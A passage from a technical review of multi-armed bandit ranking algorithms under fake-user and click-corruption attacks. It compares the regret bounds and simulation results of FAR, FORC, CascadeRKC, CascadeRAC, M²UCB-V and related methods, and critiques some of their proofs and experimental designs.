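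$$\frac{L}{K}\cdot\frac{\alpha\log T}{w^2}$$

visits, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that order $\log T$ manipulated rounds are enough to keep the chosen products on the page in all but order $\log T$ rounds, with probability above $1-K/T$. They prove a similar result for PBM-UCB.

They tested both attacks on ten MovieLens films, with three slots and 500,000 rounds. The table compares the two attacks with a simple attack of clicking on the target products from the start, and with Zuo and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker sees and edits real clicks.

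| Attack | Manipulations of CascadeUCB | Clicks lost | Manipulations of PBM-UCB | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 | 0 | 2,507 |
| Clicks on the targets from the start | 11,265 | 15,090 | 12,811 | 21,530 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 11,265 | 147,300 | 12,811 | 192,200 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 2,927 | 145,700 | 3,432 | 198,900 |

The group needs almost four times as many manipulations to do about the same damage without access to real clicks. Under CascadeUCB, the chance that a visitor clicks on something falls from about 56% with the best three films to 28% with the group's three.

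The 11,265 rounds are only 2.3% of the total, but they all come at the beginning, and the theorem assumes that no real customers arrive during them. If real customers did arrive, they would click the most popular film with probability 0.336. To keep its recorded click rate below the 0.08 used for $w$, the group would have to make up more than three quarters of the early visits.

The click rates are also high for a store. With $w$ at 0.02, the first wave alone would take about 164,000 rounds, a third of the total. The size of the catalogue matters just as much. If 1,000 films competed for the same three slots at the original click rates, the first wave would take over a million rounds, twice the experiment's total.

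## Ranking algorithms with guarantees against fake users

UCB fails in Theorem 1 because it treats every recorded examination as genuine and stops showing products with a low index. Algorithms that withstand fake users rely less on the record, keep testing products that look bad, or do both.

### Intervals that allow for fake users

Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), by Golrezaei and colleagues, is for a store that knows the fakeness budget F. After $\eta$ examinations of a product, F fake users can have shifted its empirical reward by at most $F/\eta$. FAR adds this amount to the usual allowance for chance. With $n$ products, it puts an interval around each empirical reward $r_i$ that extends in both directions by

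$$w_i=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2nT/\delta)}{\eta_i}}+\frac{F}{\eta_i},\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{nT}.$$

FAR doesn't need accurate click probabilities, only the right order. It decides that product $j$ is better than product $i$ when

$$r_i+w_i\le r_j-w_j,$$

so that the whole interval for $i$ lies below the one for $j$. It stores each decision as an edge in a graph and ranks $j$ above $i$ from then on. With high probability, every click probability stays inside its interval for the whole run, and the graph never contains a wrong edge.

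Until FAR has an edge between two products, it puts the one with less feedback first. Suppose it has an edge placing A above C but no edges for B, and the feedback counts are 900 for A, 300 for B and 50 for C. It ranks them B, A, C. B goes first because it has less feedback than A, while the edge keeps C below A even though C has the least feedback. TopRank uses a similar graph but orders products at random when the graph doesn't settle their order. FAR's rule matters on a long list, because a product that few shoppers reach falls behind in feedback and FAR moves it back up.

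In the store from Theorem 1, with 8.9 million visitors and 1,024 fake users, FAR starts with no edge between the two products, so it alternates between them. The fake users examine each product 512 times, clicking on product two 256 times and never on product one. UCB would then hide product one, but FAR keeps alternating because its intervals extend 2.26 in each direction. After about 6,600 real customers have seen each product, the empirical rewards are 0.93 and 0.50, the intervals separate, and FAR permanently ranks product one first. FAR loses about 3,300 clicks, compared with 4.4 million for UCB.

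Most of the clicks lost to this protection would be lost even if no fake users came. With F still set to 1,024, FAR would need about 5,900 examinations of each product and lose about 2,900 clicks. UCB's bound for the same store is 128 lost clicks.

Theorem 2 bounds FAR's regret by

$$O\left(n^2F+\log(nT)\sum_{i>j}\frac{1}{\Delta_{j,i}}\right),$$

where the sum covers every pair of products and $\Delta_{j,i}$ is the gap between their click probabilities. The proof shows that FAR has the right edge between two products once shoppers have examined each of them

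$$\frac{8F}{\Delta_{j,i}}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{64\log(2nT/\delta)}{\Delta_{j,i}^2}$$

times, whichever is larger. Because the less examined product goes first, a worse product can take a better one's place only until its own feedback count reaches that number. Each such mistake costs at most $\Delta_{j,i}$ clicks on average, so the gap cancels in the term with F and leaves $8F$ per pair of products. Fake users therefore cost the store no more when two products are hard to tell apart. The introduction to the paper shortens the bound to $O(\log T+F)$, which hides the factor $n^2$. Ten products form 45 pairs, and the proof allows a loss of $8F$ for each.

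FAR is slow at low click rates. With ten products, a million visitors and F = 1,000, it needs about 119,000 examinations of each product to separate click probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, compared with about 53,000 if F were zero. A store with one visible slot would run out of visitors before all ten products had been examined 119,000 times.

F only has to be an upper limit, but overestimating it increases the loss. In the two-product example, setting F ten times too high raises the loss from about 3,300 clicks to about 23,000. Setting F too low is more dangerous. With F at zero, about two dozen more fake visits would be enough for FAR to add a wrong edge. Product two would then take the only slot permanently, because FAR never removes an edge and no customer would see product one.

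### Learning at many levels

Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), also by Golrezaei and colleagues, doesn't need F as an input. It builds on an idea from Lykouris and colleagues, who ran several copies of a bandit algorithm side by side and gave some only a small random share of the data.

FORC has $\log_2 T$ levels, each with its own records and its own graph. It assigns each visit to level $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and adds the small leftover probability to level 1. With 8.9 million visitors, there are 23 levels. Of 1,024 fake visits, about 512 go to level 1, 32 to level 5 and one to level 10. For any number $F$ of fake visits, each level from $\log_2 F$ upward receives at most one on average.

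It may get a few more by chance, but with high probability none of these levels gets more than $\log(2L/\delta)+3$ fake visits, where $L=\log_2 T$ and $\delta=1/(n^3T)$. In the example, this bound is 24. (The paper describes the bound as order $\log\log T$, but $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows, so the bound is of order $\log(nT)$.) Each level can therefore use an allowance of this size in place of F.

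Level 10 is reliable but slow, since it handles only one visitor in 1,024. Level 1 handles half of all visitors and is the easiest to fool. FORC connects the two levels in both directions.

When a level adds an edge to its graph, FORC copies the edge to every lower level. If a lower level already has the opposite edge, the copy creates a cycle in its graph, so FORC discards that graph and all those below it. Visits assigned to the discarded levels then use the lowest remaining graph.

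Clicks and examinations go the other way. Level $\ell$ counts its own observations in full and those from lower levels at a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so its feedback count for product $i$ is

$$\hat\eta_i^{(\ell)}=\eta_i^{(\ell)}+\frac{1}{2^\ell}\sum_{g<\ell}\eta_i^{(g)}.$$

The weight is small enough that, at any level from $\log_2 F$ upward, all the fake visits to lower levels together count as at most one visit. FORC allows for that visit by widening each interval by $(\log(2L/\delta)+4)/\hat\eta$ instead of $(\log(2L/\delta)+3)/\hat\eta$.

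The 1,024 fake users of Theorem 1 are too few to produce a wrong edge even at level 1. The same two-wave strategy needs about 4,300. Level 1 then puts product two on top for half of all real customers. Level 2 has received half as many fake visits and still has no edge, so it shows both products equally often. After about 19,000 real customers, it has enough evidence that product one is better. FORC copies the resulting edge to level 1, finds a cycle and discards level 1's graph. By then the store has lost about 7,000 clicks. Levels 3 and above, which handle a quarter of all visits, keep testing both products until they have enough evidence of their own.

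That last cost appears in Theorem 3, which bounds FORC's regret by

$$O\left(\left(n^2F+\log T\right)\log(nT)\sum_{i>j}\frac{1}{\Delta_{j,i}}\right).$$

The paper often shortens this to $O(F\log T)$, which drops the $\log T$ inside the first bracket. Without fake users, the short form would give zero regret, which no algorithm that has to learn can achieve. The full bound in that case is of order $\log^2 T$, because each of the $\log_2 T$ levels has to learn the order separately.

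In FORC's bound, F is multiplied by $\log(nT)/\Delta$, while in FAR's it is only added. FORC's proof limits the mistakes of the low levels by comparing them with level $\log_2 F$, which may handle as few as one visit in $2F$. While that level gathers enough evidence, the low levels can make up to $2F$ times as many mistakes as it does.

The constants in FORC's guarantee are also large. For the two-product store with 1,024 fake users, the proof gives a bound of about 119 million lost clicks, far more than the store's 8.9 million visitors. FAR's bound for the same case is about 9,200. FORC's guarantee shows how the loss grows, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a store of this size.

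### Ruling products out of one slot at a time

Xie and colleagues developed two robust algorithms for the strict cascade, where regret depends only on which products are on the page. Both keep a separate list of rejected products for each slot, and add a product to the list for slot $k$ once at least $k$ other products are clearly better. For example, a product with only one clearly better rival can't take the top slot but can still appear in the second. The algorithms then fill each slot with the least examined product still allowed there.

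CascadeRKC knows the corruption level C and runs two copies of this procedure. A fast copy uses ordinary intervals and handles most visits. A slow copy with wider intervals handles one visit in C, so it expects about one corrupted visit in total. When the slow copy rules a product out, the fast copy does too. For $n$ products and $K$ slots, the regret is at most

$$O\left(\sum_{i=K+1}^{n}\frac{K\,n\,C\,\log^2(nT/\delta)}{\Delta_{i,K}}\right)$$

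with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta_{i,K}$ is now the gap between product $i$ and the $K$th best.

FAR is also given F and has a much smaller bound, but it always incurs the full loss associated with F, even if nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues introduced the two-copy design and proved that, for a single slot, it loses only order $\log T/\Delta$ per inferior option if nobody attacks. A store that expects an attack in most weeks would do better with wide intervals, and one that is rarely attacked would do better with two copies.

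CascadeRAC doesn't know C. Like FORC, it runs about $\log T$ copies and chooses copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Its regret is at most

$$O\left(\sum_{i=K+1}^{n}\frac{K\left(n\,C\log(nT/\delta)+\log T\right)\log(nT/\delta)}{\Delta_{i,K}}\right).$$

Xie and colleagues describe an attacker who sees the list before deciding whether to change the feedback. But their proof assumes her decision is independent of which copy produced the list, and the list can reveal the copy. If the fast copy has ruled a product out of the top slot and the slow copy hasn't, a list with that product on top must come from the slow copy. An attacker who could edit real customers' clicks could save her whole budget for visits that show such a list.

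Fake users can't do this because they see a list only by making a visit, and every visit counts against F whatever they then do. The same share of fake visits therefore reaches the slow copy, as it does FORC's high levels.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

All of these bounds grow at least in proportion to F or C. Lykouris and colleagues show with an example that no algorithm can avoid this. In the example, customers always want one of two options and never the other. For the first C rounds, an adversary makes the two look identical, so the algorithm can only guess and loses C/2 on average.

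In their example, the corrupted rounds involve real customers, whose lost clicks count as regret. A small change extends the example to fake users. Suppose all real customers want product one in one store and product two in another. Each of the first 2F or so visitors is fake with probability one half, and the fake visitors behave like real customers of the other store. In both stores, about half of these visitors then want each product, in random order, so no algorithm can distinguish the stores during these visits. About F of the visitors are real, so in at least one of the stores the algorithm loses at least about F/2 clicks. With two products, FAR's loss of order F is therefore the best possible, up to a constant factor.

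Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that are efficient when nobody attacks. An algorithm with regret of order $\log T$ can test an inferior option only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, so the run must include a long stretch with hardly any tests. An adversary who corrupts everything before that stretch can make the best option look inferior, and the algorithm won't detect the error until the stretch is over.

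The open question is how close an algorithm can get to these limits without knowing C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, made the largest step for a single slot. Earlier bounds multiplied C by $\log T/\Delta$. With $n$ options, their algorithm, BARBAR, has a regret of at most

$$O\left(nC+\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\left(\frac{n}{\delta}\log T\right)\right)$$

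with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between it and option $i$.

BARBAR divides the run into periods, each roughly four times as long as the last. In each period, it uses only that period's data to estimate how far every option is behind the best. It then tries the weak options less often in the next period, but never drops one completely. A burst of fake visits therefore affects the next period's choices directly, and later periods only through those choices. UCB, by contrast, keeps the fake visits in its averages for the rest of the run.

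The method needs a lot of traffic. With ten options, a million visitors and $\delta=1/T$, the first period takes about 217,000 visits, which BARBAR divides evenly among the options. The factor $n$ in front of C may also be larger than necessary. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR loses order $nC$, but leave open whether another algorithm could avoid that loss.

### Medians instead of averages

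M²UCB-V, by Ghaffari and colleagues, aims for a bound of this kind on a ranked list. It is a UCB algorithm that replaces the average with an estimate based on medians. It randomly divides a product's record into blocks of $b$ examinations, with $b$ odd. The median of a block is 1 if most of its examinations ended in a click, and 0 otherwise. For a click probability of $p$, the chance of a 1 is

$$q_b(p)=\sum_{m>b/2}\binom{b}{m}p^m(1-p)^{b-m},$$

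where $m$ is the number of clicks in the block. The algorithm takes the average of the block medians and finds the $p$ that would produce it. The idea is that a few fake records in a block can't change its median.

With C known, the algorithm first shows products in turn until each has $10C$ examinations, so that at most a tenth of any record is corrupt. To avoid having to know C, it runs versions for C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that do badly. The stated regret is

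$$O\left(nC+\frac{n\log T}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between a product that belongs on the page and one that doesn't. (The paper writes $K$ for the number of products.)

The table gives each bound from the paper that introduced the algorithm. Ghaffari and colleagues give FORC the same bound under corruption as CascadeRAC in their comparison table, but their text agrees with Theorem 3.

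| Algorithm | Knows F or C? | Order of the stated regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | yes | $n^2F+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log(nT)/\Delta$ |
| FORC | no | $(n^2F+\log T)\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log(nT)/\Delta$ |
| CascadeRKC | yes | $\sum_{\text{off page}}KnC\log^2(nT/\delta)/\Delta$ |
| CascadeRAC | no | $\sum_{\text{off page}}K(nC\log(nT/\delta)+\log T)\log(nT/\delta)/\Delta$ |
| M²UCB-V | no | $nC+n\log T/\Delta$ |

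The bounds for FAR and FORC sum over all pairs of products because shoppers in their model can leave early, so the order of products on the page matters. The other three bounds are for the strict cascade model.

Of the algorithms that don't require F or C, M²UCB-V has the best formula, but its medians work badly at the click rates of a real store. With blocks of 11 and a click probability of 0.1, only about one block in 3,400 has a median of 1. A product with 1,000 examinations has about 91 blocks, and there is a 97% chance that all their medians are zero, which makes the estimate zero too. If a single block has a median of 1, the estimate jumps to about 0.20, so it can't be near the true value of 0.1.

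A product with a click probability of 0.15 also gets an estimate of zero in 78% of cases, so the algorithm usually can't tell the two products apart. The ordinary average would estimate the first product's click probability to within about 0.01. Even with unlimited data, blocks of 11 need about 135 times as many examinations as the average to reach the same precision at a click probability of 0.1, but only 1.5 times as many at 0.5. The paper's abstract says that "no cost is paid for robustness", which is nearly true for products that half of all customers click on, but at a click probability of 0.02, only one block in about 37 million has a median of 1.

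Longer blocks make this worse, and the theory requires them. In the appendix, the block length is $\alpha\log s$ after $s$ examinations, and the proof requires $\alpha$ to be above 15, so after 1,000 examinations a block contains more than 100 examinations. At a click probability of 0.1, the chance that most of them ended in a click is less than one in $10^{24}$. The algorithm in the main text instead uses $\alpha\log s$ as the number of blocks, so block length grows almost in proportion to the number of examinations.

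These zeros affect the ranking directly. M²UCB-V's bonus is

$$A\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)\log t}{s}}+B\,\frac{\log t}{s},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate and A and B are constants. If $\hat\mu$ is zero for every product, only the last term is left. The index then depends on nothing but the number of examinations, and the store shows the least examined products, good or bad.

The proof avoids this problem by making A and B large. Both contain $1/q_b'$, where $q_b'$ is the slope of $q_b$, and this factor is enormous at low click rates. Even for blocks of 11 and a click probability of 0.1, B has to be about 42,000. With a million visitors, the bonus would then stay above 1 until a product had been examined more than 570,000 times. M²UCB-V caps the index at 1, so nearly all products would be tied for most of the run.

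The proof has another problem, which arises at any click rate. It assumes that fake records don't affect a block's median as long as they are a minority in the block, which is false for clicks. If three of the 11 records in a block are fake clicks, only three of the eight real records need to be clicks for the median to be 1. At a click probability of 0.1, a median of 1 is then about 130 times as likely as in a block with no fake clicks.

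Because the division into blocks is random, the estimate depends only on the total number of clicks and examinations. A record with 90 real clicks and 100 fake ones out of 1,000 examinations looks the same as an honest record with 190 clicks. As such records grow, the median-based estimate and the plain average both approach 0.19, so the medians filter out no more fake clicks than the average does. Any protection comes from the first phase, which keeps fake records to a tenth of the total, and the bonus has no term like FAR's $F/\eta$ to cover that tenth. As it stands, the proof doesn't establish the bound given in the table for M²UCB-V.

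The same paper adapts a version of BARBAR to ranked lists under the name CascadeCBARBAR. Its stated regret is $O(KC+K^2n\log^2T/\Delta_{\min})$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, but the paper only sketches the proof. CascadeCBARBAR uses ordinary averages, so the problems with medians don't affect it.

### Smoothed responses

An attacker who edits real feedback after seeing each choice can defeat any low-regret algorithm with total effort that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Zuo therefore aims for a high competitive ratio instead of low regret. This ratio is the learner's total reward divided by the reward from always choosing the best option.

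The defence is to make the probability of choosing each option vary smoothly with the estimates. UCB switches completely from one option to another as soon as their indices cross. Under quantal response, a rule from behavioural economics that Zuo draws on, an option with a higher estimate is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option with estimate $r$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule favours higher estimates.

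With two products whose click probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, a million visitors and $\lambda=10$, the store shows the worse product to 4.7% of visitors if the estimates are correct. It loses about 14,200 clicks, whereas UCB would lose about 46. The store's loss is 2.4% of the total, for a competitive ratio of 0.976.

Suppose an attacker has pushed the better product's estimate down to zero. The store still shows that product to 4.7% of visitors, and about 28,000 of them click. The attacker has to erase all of those clicks to keep the estimate at zero. That number grows in proportion to the number of visitors, so an attack with a small budget eventually fails.

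Without an attack, raising $\lambda$ to 20 reduces the loss to about 740 clicks. But the suppressed product would then reach only 0.25% of visitors, and the attacker would need to erase only about 1,500 clicks. Zuo proves that two algorithms of this type can bring the competitive ratio as close to 1 as the store likes, provided the total corruption grows more slowly than T. For any fixed setting, the store keeps losing a constant share of its clicks, with or without an attack.

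## What simulations show

Theorem 1 relies on a product that half of all customers click on, and FORC's guarantee can allow more lost clicks than the store has visitors. Simulations show what happens between these extremes, but only for the attacks and stores their designers chose.

### A ten-product store with early fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues simulated a store with ten products and four visible slots, which shoppers viewed in a strict cascade. The click probabilities were random numbers between 0.02 and 0.3, at least 0.02 apart. This minimum gap limits the randomness more than it seems to, because the nine gaps between products take up at least 0.18 of the 0.28 range. On average, the probabilities are evenly spaced, from about 0.29 for the best product to 0.03 for the worst.

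Each run has two million visitors, and about 20,000 of them (1%) are fake. Early on, each visitor is fake with probability three quarters, until the supply of fake users runs out after about 26,000 visits. The fake users promote the sixth- and seventh-best products, which do not belong on the page. As in Theorem 1, they click only on the products they are promoting.

CascadeUCB soon put products six and seven on the page and kept them there. Over 100 runs, its regret grew linearly until the last visitor.

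The paper shows the size of the loss only in a graph, but it can be estimated roughly from the average click probabilities. About 68% of visitors click on at least one of the four best products when these are shown together. If products six and seven replace three and four, this falls to about 60%, and the store loses roughly 150,000 clicks over the run. That is between seven and eight clicks for each fake visit, compared with more than 4,300 in the example for Theorem 1. The fake users still fix the wrong page in place, but the products they promote are not much worse than the ones they displace.

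This happens even though some of the early visitors are real customers. If three quarters of the people who examine a product are fake and never click on it, its recorded click rate is about a quarter of the true one. Even the best product has a recorded rate of about 7%, below product seven's true rate of about 12%. If only half of the early visitors were fake, product three's recorded rate would be about equal to product seven's true rate, and the attack would have almost no margin. The paper reports no runs with a smaller share of fake users.

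Golrezaei and colleagues expect real click probabilities to be smaller and closer together than those they simulated. They argue that this would help the fake users, since a smaller gap takes fewer fake clicks to close, although the store would lose less from each wrong ranking. But lower click probabilities make it harder to suppress a product. With the bonus in this simulation, a product must be examined about 1,600 times without a click before its index falls below product seven's click probability. If all the click probabilities were a tenth as large, this would take about 158,000 examinations, eight times the number of fake users in the simulation.

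### Why FORC recovered before FAR

FAR and FORC did worse than CascadeUCB at first because they were still testing all ten products. Later they settled on the right four. FORC had lower regret than FAR, even though only FAR was given the number of fake users.

Golrezaei and colleagues explain this with snapshots of FORC's graphs from a single run. By round 50,000, the fake users have almost certainly left. Level one, which handles half of all visits, has received about half of the fake ones, and its graph wrongly puts products six and seven on top. Level four handles one visit in 16 and doesn't yet have enough data to add edges.

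By round 150,000, level four has correctly placed product one above product six. FORC copies that edge to level one, where it contradicts an existing edge, so FORC discards level one's graph and possibly those of levels two and three. It then moves quickly to the best ranking.

Level four reached the right answer partly by using data from the levels below it. By round 150,000, it had handled about 9,400 visits itself. The lower levels had handled about 131,000, which each count as one sixteenth of a visit and so add the equivalent of another 8,200. Golrezaei and colleagues think that without those visits, level four would probably not have had enough feedback on products one and six by then.

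The run doesn't show the protection that FORC's theorem describes. For 20,000 fake users, the theorem relies on levels 15 and above, and level 15 handles only about 60 of the two million visitors. Level four received around 1,240 fake visits, although its intervals allow for only about four. By round 150,000, fake visits made up about 13% of both level one's and level four's records, but level one had added its edges while the fake users were still around, and level four was too slow to do so.

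FAR was slow because its intervals were wide. In the simulation, each interval includes an extra term, $F/2$ (about 9,900) divided by the feedback count. Products one and six differ by about 0.15 in click probability, so their intervals can't separate until each product has about 136,000 examinations. With ten products competing for four slots, that takes more than 300,000 visitors. FORC had the edge between these two products by round 150,000.

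FAR's theorem requires twice this allowance, so the version with the guarantee would have been even slower. But Golrezaei and colleagues report that narrower intervals make FAR more likely to settle on a bad ranking. They also say that all three algorithms would do better if the fake users came later and always clicked on something.

### The same fake records at different times

In the 2026 revision of their paper on fake data injection, Zeng and colleagues tested how much timing matters. They took ten films from MovieLens and used each film's average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as its click probability. A UCB algorithm picked one film per round for a million rounds, counting the fake records. The attacker wanted it to pick the least popular film.

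The attacker waited until a rival film had been shown 346 times, then added enough non-clicks to suppress it for the rest of the run. UCB picked the least popular film 99.68% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Almost all the exceptions were showings the attacker waited for, since nine rivals with 346 showings each come to 3,114.

For comparison, Zeng and colleagues kept the number and values of each film's fake records the same but added them at random times. UCB then picked the least popular film 0.02% of the time.

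The difference arises because a film's click rate is harder to change when it is based on more examinations. If a film has 346 examinations and a click rate of 0.8, about 2,400 non-clicks bring the rate down to 0.1. After 100,000 examinations, the same drop would take 700,000 non-clicks. When the fake records come at random times, UCB has usually found the popular films and collected a lot of real feedback on them before most of the fake non-clicks arrive.

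The attack reached the same 99.68% when it split the fake records into small batches, here of at most ten, instead of sending them in a burst.

The simulations behind these results used very high click rates. To choose the number of non-clicks, the attacker subtracts both 0.3 and an allowance for chance from the target's recorded click rate, and the result must be above zero. If the target has 346 examinations, the allowance is about 0.32, so even the least popular film needs a recorded click rate above 0.62. The rate for a store's least popular product would be far below that.

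A second experiment, on Thompson sampling, used rewards less like clicks. The attacker needed fewer than 18 fake records on average to make the algorithm pick the worst of ten options 99.99% of the time. But the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a tenth of that for a click with a probability near one half. A few observations were therefore enough to estimate an option's value accurately, and the attacker could act after only 14.

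### One long attack or many short ones

Xie and colleagues compared early and periodic attacks on ranked lists. Their simulated store has five slots, a million visitors and 500 products with click probabilities between 0 and 0.5. The attacker erases clicks on every product except the least attractive one. In the periodic attack, she does this for 10,000 visits, leaves the next 90,000 alone, and repeats. In the early attack, she corrupts only the first 100,000 visits. Both attacks affect 10% of visits.

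The researchers ran the same comparison on MovieLens with two million visitors, so the early attack there covers the first 200,000. The table shows the clicks lost, averaged over ten runs and rounded to the nearest hundred. CascadeUCB-V is a version of CascadeUCB whose bonus depends on how much a product's clicks vary. The Ranked Bandits Algorithm (RBA) is designed for feedback that an adversary controls completely.

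| Algorithm | Simulated store, periodic | Simulated store, early | MovieLens, periodic | MovieLens, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC (knows C) | 2,500 | 68,900 | 4,200 | 24,300 |
| CascadeRAC | 4,900 | 72,500 | 51,200 | 66,300 |
| CascadeUCB | 23,300 | 134,500 | 208,500 | 114,800 |
| CascadeUCB-V | 27,300 | 89,600 | 403,200 | 314,900 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 29,400 | 97,800 | 79,600 | 186,500 |
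| RBA | 31,300 | 81,400 | 89,000 | 92,200 |

In the simulated store, the early attack does more damage to every algorithm than the periodic attack. The two robust algorithms still lose the fewest clicks, but their losses grow by the largest factor, about 28 times for CascadeRKC and 15 times for CascadeRAC, compared with six times for CascadeUCB. The robust algorithms rule products out permanently, so by the time a later wave of the periodic attack arrives, they have eliminated most of the bad products, and erasing clicks can't bring those products back. CascadeUCB never rules anything out, so when the displayed products lose clicks, it starts trying others again.

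In the simulated store, the early attack shrinks CascadeRKC's lead over the best of the other four algorithms from about 20,800 clicks to 12,500, and CascadeRAC's from about 18,400 to 8,900. On MovieLens, both leads shrink slightly. Xie and colleagues write that the advantage of their algorithms is "even larger" under this attack, which is true in the simulated store when they are compared with CascadeUCB.

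Some of the early loss is unavoidable. While the attacker erases clicks, nearly every product appears worthless, so no algorithm can do much better than showing random lists. A random list gets a click from about 76% of visitors and the best list from about 97%, a loss of about 21,000 clicks over 100,000 visits. CascadeRKC lost 68,900 clicks, so most of its loss came after the attack ended, while it was still recovering.

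On MovieLens, CascadeUCB and CascadeUCB-V lost more under the periodic attack, which contradicts the simple rule that earlier attacks do more harm. The paper gives no reason. One possible reason is that each of the 20 waves in two million visits lowers the recorded click rates of the films on display, so the algorithms have to compare them with the alternatives again. But CascadeKL-UCB, also a UCB algorithm, did much better under the periodic attack.

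Xie and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted visits from 5% to 50%. Their algorithms' losses grew more slowly than those of the others. They report no run without an attack, so their results don't show how much the protection adds to losses when a store has no fake users.

### What protection costs without an attack

In simulations by Ghaffari and colleagues, CascadeRAC was consistently the worst algorithm when there was no corruption. The simulations use 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for "pizza in Philadelphia", 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from LastFM, a music site. The page has ten slots, and each run lasts 40,000 rounds. The attacker corrupts between 0% and 25% of the rounds, all at the start.

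Their own algorithm, M²UCB-V, was among the best without corruption. On Yelp and MovieLens, it had the lowest regret at every corruption level from 5% to 25%. On LastFM, it led from 5% to 15%, but CascadeRAC was slightly better from 20% upward. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that CascadeRAC systematically overestimates corruption, which would explain why it does badly without fake users and catches up under very large attacks.

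In experiments described as representative, M²UCB-V had 97.35% less regret than CascadeUCB-V and 91.60% less than CascadeRAC. If both figures come from the same runs, CascadeRAC lost about a third as many clicks as CascadeUCB-V. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that CascadeRAC withstands attacks better.

Two other algorithms did badly. FTRL ("follow the regularized leader"), which is meant to handle both honest and adversarial feedback, found the best list quickly without corruption but did worst of all when corruption exceeded 5%. CascadeCBARBAR, which has a guarantee against corruption, lost more clicks than the unprotected CascadeUCB-V in several settings. It updates its estimates only at the end of each period, and the attack stopped partway through one, so it didn't use the honest feedback that followed until the next period began.

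These runs are too short to test the theory behind the two robust algorithms. M²UCB-V first examines every product $10C$ times. Corrupting 5% of the rounds means C = 2,000, so 500 products would need ten million examinations. A run with ten slots and 40,000 rounds allows at most 400,000. The first phase fits into the run only if C is below about 80, or 0.2% of the rounds. The good results must come from versions of the algorithm set for far less corruption than there was, or from code that differs from the published procedure. The code for CascadeCBARBAR must differ from the published procedure, because with the published constants its first period would last billions of rounds.

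Ghaffari and colleagues left FORC out of these experiments because they consider it similar to CascadeRAC, with slightly weaker guarantees. They compare its regret bound with those of CascadeRAC and M²UCB-V, but none of the four papers includes a simulation comparing it with either algorithm.

### How the designs differ

| Study | Products and slots | Rounds | What the attacker does | When | Click probabilities |
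|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golrezaei and colleagues | 10 and 4 | 2 million | makes 20,000 fake visits | at the start, mixed with real visits | invented, 0.02 to 0.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 10 and 1 | 1 million | adds non-clicks for rival films | once each rival has 346 records | from film ratings |
| Xie and colleagues | 500 and 5 | 1 or 2 million | erases real clicks | at the start or in waves | invented, from ratings, or fitted to search clicks |
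| Ghaffari and colleagues | 500 to 529 and 10 | 40,000 | reverses all feedback in a visit | at the start | from ratings |

Only the first of these attackers is limited to what fake users can do on a ranked page. Zeng and colleagues' attacker adds ordinary clicks and non-clicks, but it can add them even for films that aren't on display. Xie and colleagues' attacker has to intercept real customers' feedback.

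Reversing all the feedback in a visit is more powerful than anything a fake user can do. If a shopper passes over two restaurants and clicks on the third, the reversal gives the algorithm clicks on the first two and a rejection of the third. No visitor in a cascade could produce this, because she stops at her first click. If the shopper clicks on nothing, the reversal gives the algorithm ten clicks from one visit, while a fake user can supply only one. A real store could also easily recognize and discard such records.

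The click probabilities derived from data aren't necessarily more realistic than the invented ones. People rate a film after choosing to watch it, so an average rating of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the people who see its title would click on it. Ghaffari and colleagues pass the ratings through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They don't say how they scale the ratings first, though the scaling strongly affects the click probabilities. Since M²UCB-V's medians work badly at low click rates, it could also affect which algorithm performs best. Golrezaei and colleagues' range of 0.02 to 0.3 is probably closer to a store's click rates than the film ratings are.

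In most of these experiments, the data set supplies only an average for each product, and the computer draws each click at random. Xie and colleagues come closest to simulating real people in their MovieLens and Yelp runs. For each visit, they pick one of 1,000 actual users and look up which items that user rated above 3. This preserves differences between people's tastes, but they still assume that the user reads down the list and clicks on the first item she would like. For Yandex, a search engine, they fit a cascade model to real search clicks and use it to generate the simulated clicks.

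The simulated shoppers therefore match the algorithms' assumptions. On the ranked lists, nobody leaves early, so the results don't show how slowly a product in a low slot recovers. Golrezaei and colleagues expect the same pattern when shoppers can leave at any position, but they don't report a run with such shoppers. The order of products also doesn't affect regret in a strict cascade, so these runs test only which four products FAR and FORC show, although both are designed to find the right order.

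None of the attackers adapts to the robust algorithms. Golrezaei and colleagues' fake users attack FAR and FORC with the strategy used against UCB in Theorem 1. Xie and colleagues' attacker erases clicks on a fixed schedule, and Ghaffari and colleagues' attacker spends her budget as early as possible. The results show that the robust algorithms can withstand these attacks, but other attacks may do much more harm.

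No simulation includes a fraud filter. Zeng and colleagues list this among their limitations and note that real systems may filter or audit feedback. In Golrezaei and colleagues' store, a filter might detect the first wave. While the fake users withhold clicks, about seven in eight visits end without a click, compared with about half when real customers see a random list. But all of this happens in the first 26,000 visits, when a store with new products has no normal click rate for comparison.

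## Evidence from real marketplaces

Theorem 1 describes a store that ranks products with UCB, uses only clicks, and keeps every fake visit in its records. The marketplaces that have published information about their rankings don't quite fit this description, though several have some of these features.

### How stores rank products

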